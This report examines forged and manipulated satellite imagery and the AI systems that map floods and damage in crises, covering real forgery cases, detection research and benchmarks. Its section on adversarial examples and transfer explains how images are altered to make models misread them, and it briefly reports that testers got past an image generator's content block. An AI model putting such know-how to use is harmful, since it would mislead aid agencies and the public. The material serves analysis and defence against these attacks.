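# Forged and manipulated satellite and sensor data read by AI in crises

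## How does AI read satellite and sensor data in a crisis, and where can the data be corrupted?

Remote sensing is the measurement of the Earth from a distance, mostly by satellites and aircraft. In wars and disasters, governments, aid agencies and newsrooms use it to learn what has happened in places that are hard to reach. On 26 August 2026, a glacier collapse sent a flash flood through the border region of Nepal and China, killing hundreds of people and cutting off whole valleys. The European Space Agency's *Nepal flash flood imaged by satellites* (2026) shows how images from before and after the flood gave rescuers an overview of its extent.

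Analysts struggle to keep up with the demand for crisis maps, so many organisations now let an AI model do a first reading of the data. That reading can be wrong because a sensor erred, the model misjudged what the sensor recorded, or an image was out of date. People can also corrupt the data on purpose by forging an image, altering a genuine one so that a model misreads it, or feeding a sensor a false signal.

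### From the satellite to the decision

When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), which maps disasters for humanitarian agencies, was just starting to use an AI tool for assessing building damage. UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, developed the tool with Google Research and UNOSAT. For Melissa, the team used it to analyse dozens of satellite images covering 3,776 square kilometres and more than 385,000 buildings.

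The process starts with data capture. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight and produce images that look much like aerial photographs, but they can't image the ground through cloud or in darkness. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes. SAR works at night and through cloud, and it provides information about surface roughness and structure, as Huang and Hu explain in *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026). People need training to read SAR images.

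The satellite then sends its data to the ground, where software turns the measurements into a map-ready image. The Expert Flood Monitoring Alliance's *Product Definition Document* (2025) describes this process for Sentinel-1, the European Union's radar mission. Software corrects for the satellite's orbit, removes noise, converts the recorded numbers into a standard measure of echo strength, uses an elevation model to position each pixel on the terrain, and resamples the result to 20-metre cells. Automatic checks confirm that the file opens, that its metadata are in place and that its values fall in the expected range. A file can pass these checks and still come from the wrong place or day. An image's chain of custody is the documented sequence of people and systems that handle it during this process. Provenance is a broader term for a checkable record of where data came from and every change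 made to it.

Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe how UNOSAT uses AI to assess building damage in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*. Analysts obtain images from before and after the disaster, which can take from under a day to several days, and lay building outlines over them. One model quickly marks the areas that probably have the worst damage. Analysts then compare the before and after images for a sample of buildings and label the damage by hand. A second model learns from those labels and classifies the remaining buildings. In the current version, the labelling and retraining are optional. An analyst reviews the output, corrects it where necessary and releases it to aid agencies.

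For Melissa, UN Global Pulse reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 between the tool's maps and maps that analysts made by hand, where 1 means identical. These scores are high, but they measure how similar the maps are, not the share of buildings classified correctly. In tests of the tool's first version, Bromley and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more for individual buildings only when analysts supplied a large, balanced sample of damaged and undamaged ones. Both measures treat the analysts' reading of satellite images as the truth. They show how closely the model matches the analysts, and they would be just as high if an image were a forgery that fooled the analysts too.

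Figures drawn from the map then reach people who never open it. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the Melissa maps to estimate 4.8 million tonnes of debris, or about 480,000 truckloads, and Jamaica's prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to Parliament. The tonnage alone doesn't show what images it was based on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can therefore affect both the analyst who reviews the model and the official who receives the number. Some processes include checks on the ground. UNDP's *Satellite imagery guides faster recovery in crisis zones* (2026) announces a framework with UNOSAT's parent institute that combines satellite images with on-the-ground assessments.

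Organisations differ considerably in how much of the work they automate. The World Food Programme (WFP) has a tool that automatically compares radar passes from before and after a disaster. After an earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, the tool assessed 2.1 million buildings in under five hours for less than 20 dollars, according to WFP (2026). Texas A&M University's CLARKE system grades damage building by building, and users from 63 agencies had trained on it by November 2026, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026).

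The European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service has been more cautious about using AI to assess building damage. Salamon's *Examples from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service* (2026) lists AI damage assessment as still under investigation, while the service's AI-assisted mapping of burnt land takes 7 to 12 seconds, compared with two to three minutes for a person. Its Rapid Mapping service relies on human experts and started work within about three hours of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake. The Myanmar Information Management Unit's *Conclusion of Copernicus EMS Activation* records 57 mapped areas and an estimated 17,843 affected buildings.

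### What the machine is asked to find

Researchers distinguish several image-analysis tasks. Scene classification gives a whole image one label, such as "airport" or "residential area". Object detection, known in military writing as automatic target recognition, finds particular things, such as vehicles or aircraft, and draws a box around each. Change detection compares two images of one place from different times and marks what differs. A model can also label every pixel, and many systems outline water or buildings this way.

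*Multi-Modal Attention for Automated Disaster Damage Assessment Using Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) distinguishes change detection, which establishes where something changed, from damage assessment, which must also establish what changed and how severely. A new roof and a missing roof are both changes, so damage mapping has to tell them apart.

Flood mapping is the simplest example of this comparison. Calm water reflects radar pulses away from the satellite, so a field that used to return an echo looks dark when flooded. *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service* (2026), by Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues, describes how a Copernicus service applies this to every suitable Sentinel-1 image of ice-free land. The service produces maps without human intervention, typically within five hours of capture. It uses three algorithms. One looks for dark areas in the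 new image alone, another compares the image with the last one from the same orbit, and the third compares it with the echo that past years would predict for each pixel on that date. The service marks a pixel as flooded when at least two algorithms agree, then removes rivers, lakes and seasonal water. These algorithms are statistical and do not use deep learning, but they have the same role of interpreting the image.

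Wagner and colleagues give redundancy as one reason for the three-way design. Redundancy means using several sources or methods so that the others can catch an error in one. Here it protects well against a quirk in one algorithm but much less against a bad image, because all three algorithms read the same Sentinel-1 scene. Engineers call a single fault that corrupts several supposedly independent sources a common-cause failure.

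### Where bad data gets in

Bad data can enter at several points on this path, and the point of entry largely determines who is misled.

| Way in | Point on the path | Whom it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Something staged in the real scene | Before capture | People and models; a pattern aimed at a model may mislead only the model |
| A genuine image altered afterwards | Processing, storage or sharing | Visible edits: people, and often models. Adversarial examples: models |
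| An image invented outright | Wherever someone accepts an outside file | People and models |
| A false signal sent to a sensor | At capture | People and models |
| Plain error or old data | Anywhere | Look-alikes: mostly models. Old images: people and models |

The oldest method is to stage the scene that the satellite photographs. Before the Iran war began in 2026, the US parked warplanes in southern Israel to distract Iran, which may have been watching through Chinese satellite images, according to NPR Illinois' *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026). Such an image is genuine, so a provenance record can't expose the deception. An object detector would correctly report aircraft, but a reader could draw the wrong conclusion from them.

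People alter images after capture to mislead either human viewers or AI models. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that some of the manipulated satellite images on social media were real images to which someone had added signs of damage by hand (reported by Channels TV). Such edits target human viewers, but they would probably mislead a damage model too, since it has learned what damage looks like and has no separate way to check whether the damage is real. An adversarial example targets the model, and a person looking at the same image may notice nothing odd. Someone who sees only the model's map is still misled.

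Generative models can also produce an entire scene, or part of one, that no sensor recorded. These synthetic images have legitimate uses, such as training detection models and simulating rare disasters, but should not be presented as authentic, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal. *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, describes fake satellite images as a new type of deception in the Iran war. One fake appeared to show a US strike on decoy fighter jets that Iran had painted on the ground. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, traced it to Google's AI tools. A forgery detector is software that judges whether an image is genuine, which an object detector does not check.

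A false signal corrupts data at the sensor, before there is a file to protect, so even a flawless chain of custody would preserve a false reading. Accidental interference is common enough that the flood service publishes a warning layer showing where signals from other radar satellites have degraded Sentinel-1 data. Deliberate interference targets radar, navigation receivers and other sensors.

Much bad data has no adversary behind it. Runways, car parks, sand and some land under wet snow are smooth enough to look like water on radar. Wind and rain roughen real floodwater until it no longer looks dark, and buildings and dense plants can hide it. The flood service masks out areas where radar cannot work and attaches a likelihood to the rest. Wagner and colleagues still expect a significant share of floods to go undetected because no satellite passes in time. Even with two Sentinel-1 satellites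 in orbit, most land outside Europe and other priority regions was imaged only every 6 to 12 days. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested damage mapping on 10,315 pairs of images and found that it worked rather well in many disasters, but that the more complex models tended to do worse on disasters absent from their training data.

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of buildings actually damaged, is low. In the Colombian city of Pereira, WFP's tool classed 8,918 of 81,266 buildings as damaged, about 11 percent. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of damaged buildings and 90 percent of intact ones. In a town of 10,000 buildings with 1,100 damaged, it finds 990 of those and wrongly flags 890 intact ones. If only 100 are damaged, it finds 90 and wrongly flags 990, so more than nine in ten flags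 are false. For the same reason, a forgery detector can produce mostly false alarms in a newsroom where most incoming images are genuine.

### Adversarial examples, full-knowledge tests and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a set limit, so that a model's output changes. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, give the usual notation. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The altered image *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

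f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its size and ε the limit. The definition needs a limit because anybody can change a model's answer by swapping the image for a different one. Researchers usually set ε so low that a person would not notice the change. Xu and colleagues show an image of an aeroplane that a neural network labelled "runway" with high confidence after such a change. Tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, which means little without the limit used.

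What a test result shows also depends on what the tester knew. In a full-knowledge ("white-box") test, the tester can see inside the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. A failure in such a test proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show much about how likely an outsider is to find it. A pass is more reassuring, provided the tester tried hard, since NIST records many defences that looked sound until somebody attacked them with a stronger method.

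Such tests also tend to be purely digital. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) describes its digital, high-access test as a stress test and states that it does not represent the effects of physical capture or the processing that operational images go through. Patterns on real objects face even larger obstacles. Xu and colleagues cite early work that identified two, the satellite's changing angle of view and changes in the scene over time.

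Outside attackers seldom have access to a model's internals, so transfer matters. Transfer is the degree to which an input made to mislead one model also misleads another. NIST's survey attributes it partly to different models learning similar boundaries between categories when trained for the same task. In the experiments that Xu and colleagues review, images altered using a small, older network also reduced the performance of deeper networks, to varying degrees, and had less effect on traditional non-neural classifiers. Changes meant to force a particular wrong answer transferred less well than changes meant to cause any error. SAR images seemed more vulnerable than optical ones. All of that work dates from 2022 or earlier and does not cover the large pretrained models that agencies have adopted since.

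How often anyone uses such methods outside the laboratory is unclear. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 cases that had left the detector uncertain. The attackers had made them with fairly simple edits, without the optimisation techniques common in the research literature. The fake satellite images that fact-checkers caught during the Iran war were cruder still in one respect, since they were posted on social media for people to look at.

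## Which forged satellite images have circulated in real crises?

People forged satellite images long before generative AI could. In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, and Russia's Ministry of Defence published satellite images about the shootdown under its own name. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources, compared them with dated images in Google Earth's archive and showed that the ministry's images were fabricated. *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?*, by the Indian fact-checking newsroom BOOM, recounts the case, and *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026) cites it as an example of ordinary photo editing. Neither account mentions another government believing the images or acting on them.

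Map-makers and image sellers also alter pictures, usually to hide military sites. The Federation of American Scientists, a US group that tracks nuclear weapons, gives examples in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). A Dutch company sold the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base, and Israel's official map has shown fake farms and deserts in place of several military facilities. Most of this censorship is easy to spot because the censor blurs the site or paints over it sloppily, and another platform often has a clean image. But a buyer who missed it would have a doctored file with a normal chain of custody, because it came straight from the seller.

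Reports of forged satellite images from 2025 give few details. DW mentions fake satellite images from that year's fighting between India and Pakistan. Chopra's report for the news agency AFP, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026), says that images created or edited with AI also followed that four-day war and the Russia-Ukraine conflict. Neither report describes a particular image or names the people who published and exposed it, so it's impossible to judge how far the fakes spread or who believed them. Coverage of the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran is more detailed, but it concerns other kinds of imagery. According to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, Iranian state media shared an AI-generated image of a downed F-35 fighter jet, and X users corrected an Israel Defense Forces post that used old footage of missile barrages.

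The first well-described satellite fake of 2026 concerned an attack in Niger. On 29 January militants attacked the airport in Niamey, the capital, and images soon appeared online that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor, the US satellite company formerly called Maxar, had photographed the airport from orbit that day and could see that the online image did not match. Vantor's Stephen Wood explained in SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that the image showed a different airport. SpaceNews adds that news reports of the attack had used the image, so it misled at least some journalists. Its maker is unknown. The image could plausibly have led an airline or an embassy to change its plans, but neither SpaceNews nor Chopra reports that any did.

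### The Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel began striking Iran, and Iran fired back at US bases in the Gulf. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported that BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, had authenticated videos of Iranian drones and missiles hitting the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain that day. By the following day, a pair of satellite images was circulating on X. The *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper with links to the Iranian state, had posted them as "before" and "after" views of an American radar in Qatar and said the radar was completely destroyed.

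Both images showed the Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain, not a site in Qatar. The "before" image was a genuine Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025, and the "after" image was the same capture with AI-generated damage. The same cars stood in the same places in both, although the images were supposedly taken before and after an attack. Some buildings had changed shape between the two, and new ones had appeared. Google's detection tool also found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI image tools embed. Fact-checkers established where the picture came from and who spread it, but AFP, DW and the Australian news agency AAP do not say who made it.

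Fact-checkers exposed the forgery quickly. On 3 March, Summers (2026) explained it for AAP in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* and noted that BBC Verify and Misbar, an Arabic fact-checking site, had already debunked it. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* entry also credits Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Even so, DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post alone, and Chopra puts the total in the millions as users reposted the images in several languages. These view counts don't show how many people believed the images, or how many saw them only in a post that debunked them.

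This case is more awkward than a plain invention because Iran had hit the base in the picture. *The New York Times* published satellite photographs from Planet Labs and Airbus that show real damage in Manama, and Reuters published others in which a white dome visible in the forgery is also damaged. The details differ from those in the fake. Al Jazeera had also reported that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid, the US air base in Qatar that many social media users named as the site. A reader who checked would have found that Iran had attacked US bases in both Bahrain and Qatar, and might have taken this as confirmation of the picture.

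The picture showed the wrong buildings in the wrong country, so it gave damage assessors no evidence about a radar in Qatar. A damage-mapping model given the forged pair would probably have marked buildings as destroyed.

Forgers also used the names of real companies. In January someone opened an X account in the name of MizarVision, a Shanghai firm that analyses satellite images, using stolen logos and an invented location in "Chinatown, Portland". The account posted images with MizarVision watermarks, including one that purported to show the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar on fire. DW identified the image as fake because the smoke plumes were nearly identical copies of one another, although the layout of the oil tanks was real. As in Bahrain, the forgery related to a real event, since Iranian missiles had targeted Qatar's gas facilities. MizarVision had warned in February that it publishes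 only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and that any X account under its name was an impostor. The account is no longer on X. DW also found a fake satellite image of burning Qatari oil fields that people had reposted even though the mark of Google's Gemini was visible in one corner.

According to SpaceNews, MizarVision posted an image on X on 28 February of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled a picture that Vantor had released earlier that day from its WorldView-1 satellite, but it was in colour, and WorldView-1 records only black and white. Wood told SpaceNews that MizarVision had used an AI program to colour Vantor's picture, and that he had never before seen anyone alter Vantor's images without permission. If MizarVision has no account on X, the impostor account may have posted the image instead. The SpaceNews article includes no reply from MizarVision,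 and the claim that AI did the colouring rests on Wood's judgement.

If Wood is right, this was a much milder alteration than the Bahrain fake, and the image still correctly showed whether a ship was burning at Konarak. But a generative model would have produced the colours without measuring them. Analysts use colour to tell burnt ground from shadow or shallow water from deep, and image models use it too, so anyone who took these colours for measurements could draw conclusions that the satellite data doesn't support.

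The Bahrain forgery exaggerated a real attack, but the fake image of a US strike on painted decoy jets, mentioned earlier, was the only visual "proof" of a story that may have been entirely invented. One post with the image drew more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to Islam. Its caption claimed that Iran had used such decoys at more than a hundred airbases. Iran had not confirmed this, according to Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images*. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, flagged the picture, which had gibberish where the map coordinates should be.

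It is hard to say how common forged satellite images are. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-generated fakes about the war in the first two weeks of fighting, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, but that count covers pictures and videos of every kind, and The Decoder does not say how many were satellite images. Brady Africk, the open-source researcher, told Chopra that manipulated satellite images had become more frequent around major events. Frank Backes, who runs an organisation through which space companies share security information, told SpaceNews that faking them had not become the norm "by any means". Both could easily be right, because the number of fakes can multiply several times over and remain a tiny share of all the satellite images in use.

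The known cases are also a skewed sample. Fact-checkers look at what goes viral, and most of the fakes they caught had an obvious flaw, such as copied smoke or a nonsensical caption. They would probably miss a careful forgery sent privately to a few people. We can therefore learn a good deal from the public record about propaganda aimed at large audiences, but very little about targeted deception.

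### Google Earth's image generator

The Bahrain forgery needed a picture from Google Earth and a separate AI tool. On 30 July 2026, Google added AI image generation to Google Earth. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, Horowitz (2026) announced that users of the web version could zoom in on a place, click a button and type what they wanted to see there. Nano Banana 2, Google's image-generation model, then produced a picture based on the real view. Horowitz, the product manager, suggested rebuilding Pompeii for a history class or adding a cabin to an empty lot. The feature was available worldwide at launch.

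Researchers and journalists began testing Google's AI satellite image tool within hours of its launch. Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source investigator, asked for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that the broadcaster's own tests produced images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and a flooded US Capitol. AFP's journalists generated images of an explosion in Paris, an Islamic State training ground in Syria and floods across Bangladesh, according to AFP's *Google launches new satellite image AI tool, alarming researchers* (2026). An author at the Federation of American Scientists placed a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and invited readers to tell them apart.

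The testers wanted to see whether the tool would produce something alarming. They did not test it systematically, and nobody published the share of requests it refused. Google said that it blocked harmful topics, and BBC Verify did run into a block, though BOOM reports that the team got past it without much trouble. These few successes show that the block did not stop an ordinary user from producing a convincing picture of a disaster that never happened. It is much harder to say what effect such pictures would have had if they had circulated.

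Google had other safeguards. In its help page *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, it told users that every generated image carried visible and invisible watermarks, and that they could save images only inside their own Google Earth projects. It also stressed that nobody else would see the pictures in the main map, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). But people took screenshots, and Google's withdrawal statement referred to screenshots of generated images that appeared to break its policies. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies images from wars, reported that users were already inventing military positions and relabelling buildings as schools.

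Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after launching it. Schenck (2026), in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation*, reported that the company described this as a pause and planned to bring the tool back with stricter guardrails. It has probably not done so, since Google Earth's release notes, which run to 30 November 2026, list no return of image generation. This is weak evidence, however, because the notes never listed the July launch either.

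Much of the anger was about the tool being in Google Earth. Fortune (2026) observed that people generally expect fiction from an image generator, but had treated Google Earth as a visual record of the physical world for nearly two decades. Fact-checkers use it as their reference. Bellingcat relied on its archive in the MH17 case, and people exposed the Bahrain fake by finding the original there. Van Ess argued that a forgery made in Google Earth doesn't need to look convincing by itself, because "it inherits the credibility of the map it was born on". Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience, a London group that investigates online disinformation, feared that trust in satellite images could collapse overnight.

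The argument for less alarm is that the tool gave forgers little they didn't already have. Anlen and Gregory, who work for the human rights organisation WITNESS and strongly criticise Google, accept that nobody needed this feature to manipulate a satellite image and that other tools could give similar results. They object that Google made it effortless and made it seem normal. Jake Godin of Bellingcat similarly expected more fakes because the process had become simpler. That seems right, but the feature was live for about a day, too short to measure any effect on the number of forgeries. Reporters found many people making fakes with it, but none of the accounts from NPR, AFP, BOOM or the federation includes one that spread as news and fooled a newsroom or an official.

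### Has any government acted on a forged satellite image?

None of these reports and fact-checks describes a government, army or aid agency making a decision because of a forged satellite image. In the known cases, governments and bodies close to them appear mainly as publishers of fakes. The people fooled were social media users and, in the Niamey case, journalists.

That absence is weaker evidence than it might seem. Fact-checkers trace an image to its origin but seldom ask who relied on it. Governments rarely publish the evidence behind wartime decisions, and an official who was fooled by a fake has little reason to admit it. A forgery's effect on a decision could easily stay secret for years.

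Officials do fall for other kinds of fake. During the Iran war, Texas governor Greg Abbott reposted a clip from the video game *War Thunder* with the words "Bye bye", then deleted it after X users pointed out that it was game footage, according to TechBriefly (2026). The clip is not known to have influenced anything beyond his post. The clearest example of a fake with a practical effect is an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly rattled financial markets in 2023, as AFP recalls. It was not a satellite image, and prices soon recovered. But traders could react to it within minutes, and a minister or general under similar time pressure might do the same.

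The Federation of American Scientists thinks forged satellite images alone are unlikely to start wars or influence targeting. It worries more about panic, confusion and sudden swings in public opinion. It also considers that a government might persuade a map provider to retouch images of a new missile silo to make it look harmless. It thinks this would not fool another country's military intelligence but could badly mislead independent analysts, who depend on public platforms.

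This reasoning is strongest for states with their own satellites. US commanders did not have to rely on the *Tehran Times* to know the condition of their radar. It is less reassuring for a small state, a city government or an aid agency, which may have only the images that companies sell or other people pass on. During the Iran war, the main commercial providers were delaying or withholding pictures of the region. Africk warned that people who act on manipulated images without checking them could end up supporting a war or moving markets, but he gave no example of a satellite image that had led to either.

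There is also no public report of a forged satellite image reaching one of the AI systems that map floods or damage. The forgeries spread on social media and news sites, but a service such as the Copernicus flood monitor takes its images directly from the Sentinel-1 mission. A picture posted on X therefore cannot reach it. A team that accepted files from partners or the press would be more exposed to forgeries.

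During the Iran war, *Der Spiegel* removed several images from its coverage that were very likely AI-generated. They were press photographs rather than satellite images. According to The Decoder, an agency called SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them on to German image databases. *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and the broadcaster WDR were among the other outlets affected. An Iranian photographer admitted putting images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards into the supply chain without labelling them. This was a common-cause failure, so an editor who doubted one of the pictures and checked whether other papers had it would have found that they did.

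## Can people or software tell a forged satellite image from a real one?

Most of the fakes that fact-checkers caught during the Iran war had an obvious flaw. A careful forgery may have none, which makes it much harder to detect. In *Deep fake geography* (2021), Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and four colleagues made what they describe as the first attempt to detect AI-generated satellite images.

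In 2019, an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency warned that people were using AI to manipulate satellite images. The researchers described in the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021) couldn't get safe access to any of these images, so they made their own. Their dataset had 8,064 images of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing, half of them synthetic. One synthetic image published in the article shows a Tacoma neighbourhood with its real street plan but the look of Beijing.

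According to Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021), software that measured 26 features of each image, including brightness and colour, caught 94 percent of the fakes but also labelled some genuine images as fake, which lowered its overall reliability to 73 percent. If that figure is the share of all images judged correctly, and half the test images were fake, the software got only about half of the genuine ones right.

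Zhao and colleagues wrote that telling the images apart by eye was "nearly impossible", but this was their impression rather than an experimental result.

### How well people do

Few experiments have measured how well people spot synthetic images of the Earth. The most informative is by Yates, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of synthetic aerial imagery using unconditional generative adversarial networks*. They showed 94 people, mostly students, academics and data scientists in Britain, 100 pairs of small aerial images each. The participants knew that every pair had one genuine and one synthetic image, and they could take as long as they liked. They picked out the synthetic image 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

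An analyst or editor normally has to judge one image alone, which is harder than choosing between two. Under the standard statistical model for such experiments, 68 percent accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 63 percent on single images. Yates and colleagues also expected people to do worse if nobody had warned them that there was a fake.

Experience seemed to help. People who rated their experience with such images as low scored 62.9 percent, those with moderate experience 77.2 percent and those with high experience 83.8 percent. But the top group had only eight people, too few to show how good specialists are. A later eye-tracking study, *Accurate detection methods for GAN-generated earth observation images using expert visual perception* (Yates, 2023), found that experts searched the images more efficiently and effectively than novices. Both studies used an older kind of generator,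 so people would probably find today's synthetic images harder to spot.

*HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) describes a test of whether people can tell generated radar images from real ones, run by the developers of the generator. Neither the participants nor the people running the test knew which images were genuine, and even the experts misjudged about 35 percent. The developers concluded that their images were close to the limits of what people can distinguish. That seems too strong, because random guessing would misjudge half, and the developers had an interest in a high error rate.

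Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, collected more than 30,000 human ratings of synthetic images of nuclear power plants. People rated how authentic each image looked on a scale from 1 to 5, so the ratings do not show how often they would have been fooled. Automatic quality scores, which developers often use to judge how realistic a generator's output is, ran opposite to the human ratings. Yates and colleagues found no significant link between such scores and how often people spotted the fake. A generator's published quality score is therefore a poor guide to how many people its images would deceive.

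The best evidence on professionals comes from photographs of people, not satellite images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk on the typical flaws in AI-generated images, and then judged another 40. The researchers swapped the two sets of images between groups so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

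Before the talk, the analysts judged 72 percent of the images correctly. Members of the public had scored about 75 percent on the larger collection the images came from. Matthew Groh, who gave the talk, told Kellogg Insight in *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* that people who handle such content professionally are "not necessarily better". The talk raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), mostly because they mistook fewer genuine photographs for fakes. Earlier training experiments had usually made people more suspicious of genuine pictures.

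It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to satellite images, because much of the talk was about hands, eyes and skin, which no satellite image shows. The researchers also tested the analysts right after the talk, so the experiment did not measure how long the improvement lasts.

People's accuracy on ordinary pictures varies a good deal with the choice of images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people and found that 62 percent were correct. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult cases, and 165 people scored 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

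None of these experiments tested professional imagery analysts on optical satellite images from current generators. Such analysts might well do better than the figures suggest, because at work they can often compare an image with earlier ones of the same place, while the experiments showed each image without context. On the other hand, about half the images in the experiments were fake, and analysts at work seldom have reason to expect so many.

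### What a forgery detector learns

Developers train a forgery detector on a set of genuine images and a set of synthetic ones. They don't tell it what makes an image fake, so it learns whatever differences separate the two sets. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, group existing detectors by the kind of difference they use. Some rely on low-level traces, such as noise patterns or fine texture, that differ between camera images and generated ones. Others use high-level features, roughly what the image shows and how its parts fit together. Several combine the two. For many newer detectors, developers take a large vision model already trained on a vast number of images, leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output.

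A detector trained on example images can only compare a new image with those examples, and it has no information about what is actually at the location shown. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on how well the training images represent the ones it is later used on.

Some differences between the real and fake satellite images in research collections are accidental. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reports that blurred and warped features, and even website logos, gave away the fakes in existing collections. A detector can score very well on such a collection by learning to recognise its particular flaws, and then fail on a fake without them.

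In *Deepfake Geography*, a study unrelated to Zhao's, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on about 138,000 images from two older collections. The vision transformer classified 95 percent of the test images correctly, and the convolutional network 87 percent. But the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the scores show little about how well the networks would detect fakes from other sources.

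### The Oak Ridge benchmark

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States released a harder test in November 2026, the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset (GDD), which has 18,410 images. The 16,000 images for testing forgery detectors include 8,500 genuine satellite and aerial images from six public collections and 7,500 fully synthetic ones from eight generators. The other 2,410 are genuine scenes that the researchers altered in places, for testing models that mark the altered region.

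Arndt and colleagues first tested whether detectors trained on one collection work on another. They trained five detectors on RSFAKE-1M, a collection of a million images, half of them fake. They averaged each detector's accuracy on genuine images and on fakes, so guessing would score 50 percent. The detectors scored 88 to 98 percent on new images from RSFAKE-1M but 47 to 72 percent on GDD. Detectors trained on the images that Zhao's team made in 2021 scored 98 to 100 percent on those images but 45 to 64 percent on GDD.

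Each detector did better on unfamiliar collections, on average, after training on GDD than after training on RSFAKE-1M, even though GDD has about 2 percent as many images. Variety in the training images seems to matter more than their number. The best detector still averaged only 86 percent on the other three collections.

The researchers then trained the detectors on GDD and ran three tests, each with less familiar images than the one before. The first used the same generators and the same collections of genuine images as the training. The second used fakes from three generators not used in training. The third kept those fakes but took its genuine images from three new collections.

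| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new genuine sources | Genuine images judged correctly in the last test | Fakes judged correctly in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 93% | 72% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 54% | 83% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 68% | 72% |

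AIDE, the best detector on new generators, fell from 99 percent to 89 and then to 81. DINOv3-sup, a simple design that the Oak Ridge team added, finished one point higher than AIDE. UnivFD improved in the last test but performed badly throughout.

Finding the altered part of an image is a separate task, and it matters in cases like the Bahrain forgery, where most of the picture was a genuine capture. Arndt and colleagues tested a model called TruFor on this task using the F1 score, which combines the share of altered pixels the model found with the share of pixels it marked that really were altered. A perfect score is 1. TruFor scored 0.95 on the collection it had trained on and 0.27 on GDD. After training on GDD, it scored 0.80 there but only 0.41 on the other collection.

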